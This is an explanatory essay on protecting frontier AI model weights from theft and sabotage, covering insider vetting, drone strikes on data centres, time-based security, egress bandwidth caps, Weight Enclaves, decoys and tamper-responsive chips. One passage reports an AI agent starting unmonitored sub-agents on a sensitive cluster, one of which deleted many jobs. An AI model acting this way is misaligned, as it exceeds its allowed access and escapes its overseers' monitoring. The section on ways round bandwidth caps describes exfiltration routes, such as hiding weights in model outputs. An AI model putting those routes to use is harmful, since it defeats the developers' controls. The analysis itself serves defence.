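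Vetting should reduce the number of willing insiders, but there are limits to what a private company can do. The drafters want background checks every 13 months for those with the most access, and concede that protection against a state may require the government's help. Even a loyal employee may be deceived about who is asking for help. RAND points out that a foreign agency can pose as someone else, and might tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the aim is transparency. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access to them. Others thought that restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable.

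### Sabotage from outside the fence

A saboteur can stop a data centre without entering it, by attacking the power, cooling or fibre links it depends on. Parts of these may lie on land that the data centre's owner neither guards nor controls, and each exposed part is a separate target with its own path. At an unguarded substation nearby, the task may take a few minutes, and the first alarm may be the loss of power, which comes too late for the data centre's guards to interrupt the attack.

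A power failure can also help a thief. In 2019, a fire at a building site near the Grünes Gewölbe, a treasure museum in Dresden, disabled the local substation and cut power to the museum and the streetlights. Guards eventually saw the intruders on camera and called the police, who came too late to save treasures worth about a billion euros. A data centre with good backup power should keep its cameras and sensors running, but its designer still has to consider how guards would respond during a neighbourhood blackout with a fire next door.

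Thiergart and colleagues include availability among their aims, but their choice of building rules depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. They leave open how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Where the owner can't guard the equipment, the realistic defence is to be able to keep running without it, using generators, a second power feed and fibre that leaves the site by another route.

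### Drones

In 2026, several states attacked data centres from the air. The day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain. Both were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that customers had permanently lost data. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres disrupted internet access for 100,000 households.

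Ukraine then attacked data centres used by Russia's AI industry. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes a strike that knocked parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga offline, the second such strike in two days. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, describes a drone strike on 14 October on a data centre in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. It followed three attacks within a week on sites belonging to the technology company Yandex, which held all three of the company's working supercomputers. Neither company has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers.

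Sberbank's services kept running, while Yandex's taxi and food delivery businesses reported disruption. Some Russian commentators credited Sberbank's better protection. The strike may also have hit a site that mattered less to daily business, since the large supercomputer planned for Balakovo was not due to start operating until 2027.

The timing rule still applies to a drone, but fences and guards don't help. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in five minutes, so a defender who wants five minutes' warning needs radar that can detect it 15 kilometres away. The defender also needs a weapon that can bring it down before it arrives. In practice this takes a military, and Russia's digital ministry was in talks with the armed forces about protecting data centres that same week. Deterrence matters more here than it does against burglars, because a state that attacks openly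 has to expect retaliation. It is less effective once a war has begun, as it had when Iran struck the Gulf.

A drone also can't steal anything. The developer can restore destroyed weights from a backup elsewhere, although every backup gives a thief another place to steal them from. The chips are harder to replace, especially for Russian companies that have to get around Western sanctions to buy them.

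## What changes when the asset can be copied over a network?

An owner can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what is left. But copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place and the developer's products working, so no inventory would reveal the theft.

Defenders often notice an intruder because something has gone missing. An employee at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which no monitoring system covered, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own account, staff discovered these agents only because of the deletion. If that agent had copied a file instead, staff might never have found out.

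Pursuing the thief doesn't help much once the weights have been copied. Guards at a nuclear site may still catch a thief on the way out, but a thief who copies weights over a network has got away as soon as the transfer finishes. Detection after that point can help the developer fix the weakness and warn others, though it cannot undo the theft. If police later seize a copy of the weights, they cannot tell how many other copies exist, so seizing it does not reverse the theft in the way that returning stolen jewels would.

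Stopping a transfer halfway helps, because a model with half its weights missing is of little use. But the thief keeps whatever has arrived and can come back for the rest, whereas a burglar chased away by guards usually has to start again.

### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, applied the timing rule to computer networks in the 1990s. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners and vendors. The central one is

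P > D + R

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time it takes to detect the attack and R the time it takes to react. This is equivalent to Sandia's rule. Sandia's engineers start the clock at the first alarm, while Schwartau starts it at the beginning of the attack and adds the time before anyone notices to the defender's side.

In Schwartau's example, robbers attack a jewellery shop and expect the police two minutes after the alarm. Detection takes one second. If the window offers no protection, the robbers have 121 seconds, so the owner needs glass that holds longer than that.

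Schwartau doubted that anyone could put such a number on a computer's defences. According to IT World Canada, he told an audience in Toronto that nobody could fully rely on a protection of unknown strength. In Times Higher Education in 2000, he recommended speeding up detection and reaction instead, and measuring risk by exposure time, the length of time an intruder can act freely.

Detection can account for nearly all of the time an asset is exposed. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use its models, but they did not reach the weights. According to ai.rud.is, one of the models, Mythos Preview, was reachable for about two weeks, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A faster response would have barely shortened the exposure.

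### Hacking the alarm before climbing the fence

Sandia's engineers approached computers from the other direction, by asking what happens if an intruder hacks the alarm system first. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, added this step to EASI. They assumed that a successful hacker could disable every sensor and lock that the network controlled. In the method they preferred, the chance that the site stops the attack is

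P(E) = 1 − (1 − P(EP)) × (1 − P(EC))

where P(EP) is the chance that the remaining physical defences stop the intruder and P(EC) the chance that the network keeps the hacker out.

Suppose the physical defences normally stop 80% of intruders, but only 20% after a successful hack. If the network keeps out half of all hackers, the site stops 60% of attacks that begin with hacking, so the attacker should hack first. If the network keeps out 90%, the site stops 92% of such attacks, so the attacker should skip the hack and break in physically. Gordon and Wyss conclude that physical and network security have to be balanced, much like the defences on different sides of a building.

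However, the formula assumes that a hacker who fails gives up. If the hacker can still try to get past the fence afterwards, the site in the second case stops only 74% of attacks, and the attacker does better by trying to hack first, unless the failed attempt alerts the guards. The method also assigns hacking a probability but no duration, and Gordon and Wyss chose the probabilities arbitrarily.

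*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, does include durations. Their program, PACRAT, simulates an intruder who can move between rooms and computer networks. The first target was a switch at an electrical substation, which the intruder could open by hand or by computer. Although the model was coarse, it showed that one site was much more secure than its operators thought, because its alarms and access controls ran on separate systems.

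The delay values for software defences were placeholders. A firewall, two-factor authentication and a network access control system all had a delay of 3 against a stealthy attacker and 6 against one in a hurry. It is not clear why an attacker in a hurry should take twice as long. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that measured delay and detection values are not widely available for computer defences.

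More testing would help only up to a point. Testers can time how long it takes to cut through a steel door and repeat the test on another, but the delay from a piece of software depends much more on what the attacker knows. Someone with a stolen password or an unpublished flaw may get through in a second, while everyone else is stuck for months. The attacker can also do the slow part at home, on a copy of the same software, where the defender has no sensors. That work adds nothing to the time available for a response, just as the unwatched outer wall added nothing in the earlier example.

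### A delay that anyone can calculate

A thief who has beaten every password and firewall still has to get the data out. The time this takes is the size of the file divided by the outbound bandwidth, which is the rate at which data can leave. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so for an illustrative one-terabyte file:

| Outbound bandwidth | Time to copy the file | Share copied in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
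| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.5% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.045% |

Real files may be larger. Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte" weights in its risk report of February 2026.

Suppose a developer needs a day after the first alarm to find the leak and cut the connection. At 100 megabits per second, the thief finishes copying before then, even if the alarm sounds at the first byte. At 1 megabit per second, an alarm after 91 days would still be early enough. The slower transfer moves the critical detection point almost to the end of the theft, without any improvement in the sensors or the response.

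The bandwidth limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined. If 10,000 servers each have their own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 10 gigabits per second and copy the whole file out in 13 minutes.

### Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 standard relies heavily on this calculation. Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that needs direct access to the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Hardware would cap the rate at which data leaves the enclave. They write that such caps prevent the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected".

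A cap on the rate at which data can leave the network only delays the theft of a model's weights. An undetected leak of 1 megabit per second would copy a full terabyte in about three months. To make the theft take two years, by which time the model might be well out of date, the cap would have to be about 127 kilobits per second, which is enough for roughly 2,600 words of plain text per second.

The draft is mainly for developers who use their best models internally to automate AI research, and a research team could probably work within such a cap. A public chatbot could not, because a million users who each receive ten words a second need about 480 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could be copied out in under five hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that developers would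 otherwise need different controls.

Developers can save bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by sending out only the final answer without the model's reasoning. Training is harder under these limits. Each enclave has to be in a single building with no direct network link to another enclave, so larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work if couriers carried updates between sites once a day.

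### What Anthropic has done so far

In 2025, Anthropic began limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, using what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls. It aimed to reach limits so low that a thief who had seriously compromised its other defences would still find it very difficult to finish before being detected. Security systems can also block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. This approach follows the ordinary timing rule, because it relies on a person or system noticing the theft.

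The work also required the company to learn what data normally leaves its systems, which helps with detection. But the announcement didn't state the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a transfer would take. The company has good reason to keep the figure secret, since a thief could also use it.

The controls were still in place in August 2026, listed among ten protections for weights in Anthropic's latest risk report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. The protections are still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic says no leading developer currently meets that standard.

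In 2025, Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case these become necessary. In May 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow down its work, but had postponed the matching physical security. It now plans to run some inference (using a trained model to answer requests) in isolated environments soon.

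### Ways round the cap

A thief can shorten the delay by compressing the file first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the delay from 93 days to 23. Developers should therefore calculate the delay for the smallest version worth stealing. Compression would be harder in a Weight Enclave, because the thief would have to do it on machines that accept only approved, signed software.

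The thief can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, which the network has to let out. The cap still limits the rate, but the traffic no longer looks unusual. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and such a check could make it harder to hide data in them.

A thief can also leave the weights alone and train a second model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the second model's abilities. If each transcript takes up 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them can pass through a cap of 1 megabit per second in a little over two hours. The thief gets only an imitation, but it may be good enough.

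A network cap does not slow someone who carries out a drive. Walking out with a terabyte in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, so guards and searches at the door matter again. The draft SL5 standard makes the guards' job harder because it creates legitimate reasons for drives to leave the building. Encryption protects a stolen drive only as long as the thief lacks the key. The thief can steal the key months after the drive, and a typical key is 256 bits long, short enough to write on a piece of paper.

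The bandwidth cap is least useful for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A 50-kilobyte document explaining a new training method can be sent in less than half a second under a cap of 1 megabit per second. An employee may also be able to explain the method in conversation, without using a network.

These insights can be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of improvements would need an eighth as much computation to reach the same performance.

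Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could readily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely at conferences. The main defence is compartmentalization, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This limits how much a single leak can reveal, but it doesn't give anyone time to respond. It also slows research, because researchers make progress by talking to each other. At the highest levels of protection, developers might have to restrict their researchers' travel and communication.

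### Decoys

A slow transfer helps only if somebody notices the theft in time, and a decoy is one of the cheaper ways to detect it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a fake model file that a security engineer leaves where authorised users are unlikely to go. When someone loads the file, hidden code looks up a unique internet address, and the lookup triggers an alert. A well-placed decoy produces few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

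However, the alert may come late, because the thief may have copied the decoy, and perhaps the real model too, before loading anything. A thief who opens the file on a computer with no internet connection never triggers the alert. The decoy also needs a file format that can run code. NVIDIA recommends safer formats for real models, so a careful thief might find the decoy suspicious.

An alert when someone first reads the decoy would be much more useful, because it could come before the transfer. A bandwidth cap makes the decoy more effective, because a thief may spend three months copying it if it is as large as the real file and they can't tell the two apart.

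### Responses that need no guards

Automatic blocking can reduce the response time to a network theft almost to zero, because a computer can cut a connection in well under a second, while guards have to travel to the intruder. The difficulty is deciding when to block. If an automatic system disconnects a busy service whenever traffic looks odd, customers lose access, and an attacker can cause an outage by setting off the alarm. Staff may then turn the system off, just as guards stop answering a faulty sensor. MacDonald and colleagues suggest matching the response to the type of detection and the evidence so far. A developer could first slow a suspicious connection down, then cut it only if the evidence gets stronger.

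Chips could protect against an intruder in the building by erasing their own secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses enclosures that detect tampering with a fine electrical mesh or with radio waves. The chip could then delete its memory and the key it needs to start up. More drastic designs blow internal fuses or ignite a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface.

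Ease of copying helps the defender here because a developer with a backup, unlike a holder of plutonium, can destroy the asset to keep it from a thief and restore it the next day. If the stored weights are encrypted, erasing the key makes them unreadable and is much quicker than overwriting a terabyte. The defender also has to clear the chip's working memory, where the weights are unencrypted during computation.

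False alarms are a serious obstacle at this scale. If each chip has one false alarm per century, a data centre with 100,000 chips will have nearly three a day. Restoring a deleted key that often would be a nuisance, especially if each alarm interrupts a training run, but destroying that many expensive chips would be hard to justify. The destructive options therefore need far more reliable sensors.

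An attacker might also cut the power before opening the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries, or a key that the chip derives from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key even without power. Much of the existing research concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need an enclosure that also lets heat escape.

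### One-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre that relies more on isolation. It would only run trained models and would have only the features needed to do so. Its designers would divide the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. They would use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

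No hacker, however skilled, can send weights out through a data diode that only lets requests in. But the model's answers still have to leave by another route, which presumably needs a cap on outgoing data or strict checks.

RAND says that developers could build such a centre today with proven technology and that it would meet SL5. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, but its new claim covers a much narrower task. The software is fixed, outside connections are few and hardly anyone may enter, so the design would suit few commercial services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The developer would still have to train the model somewhere else and protect the weights there.
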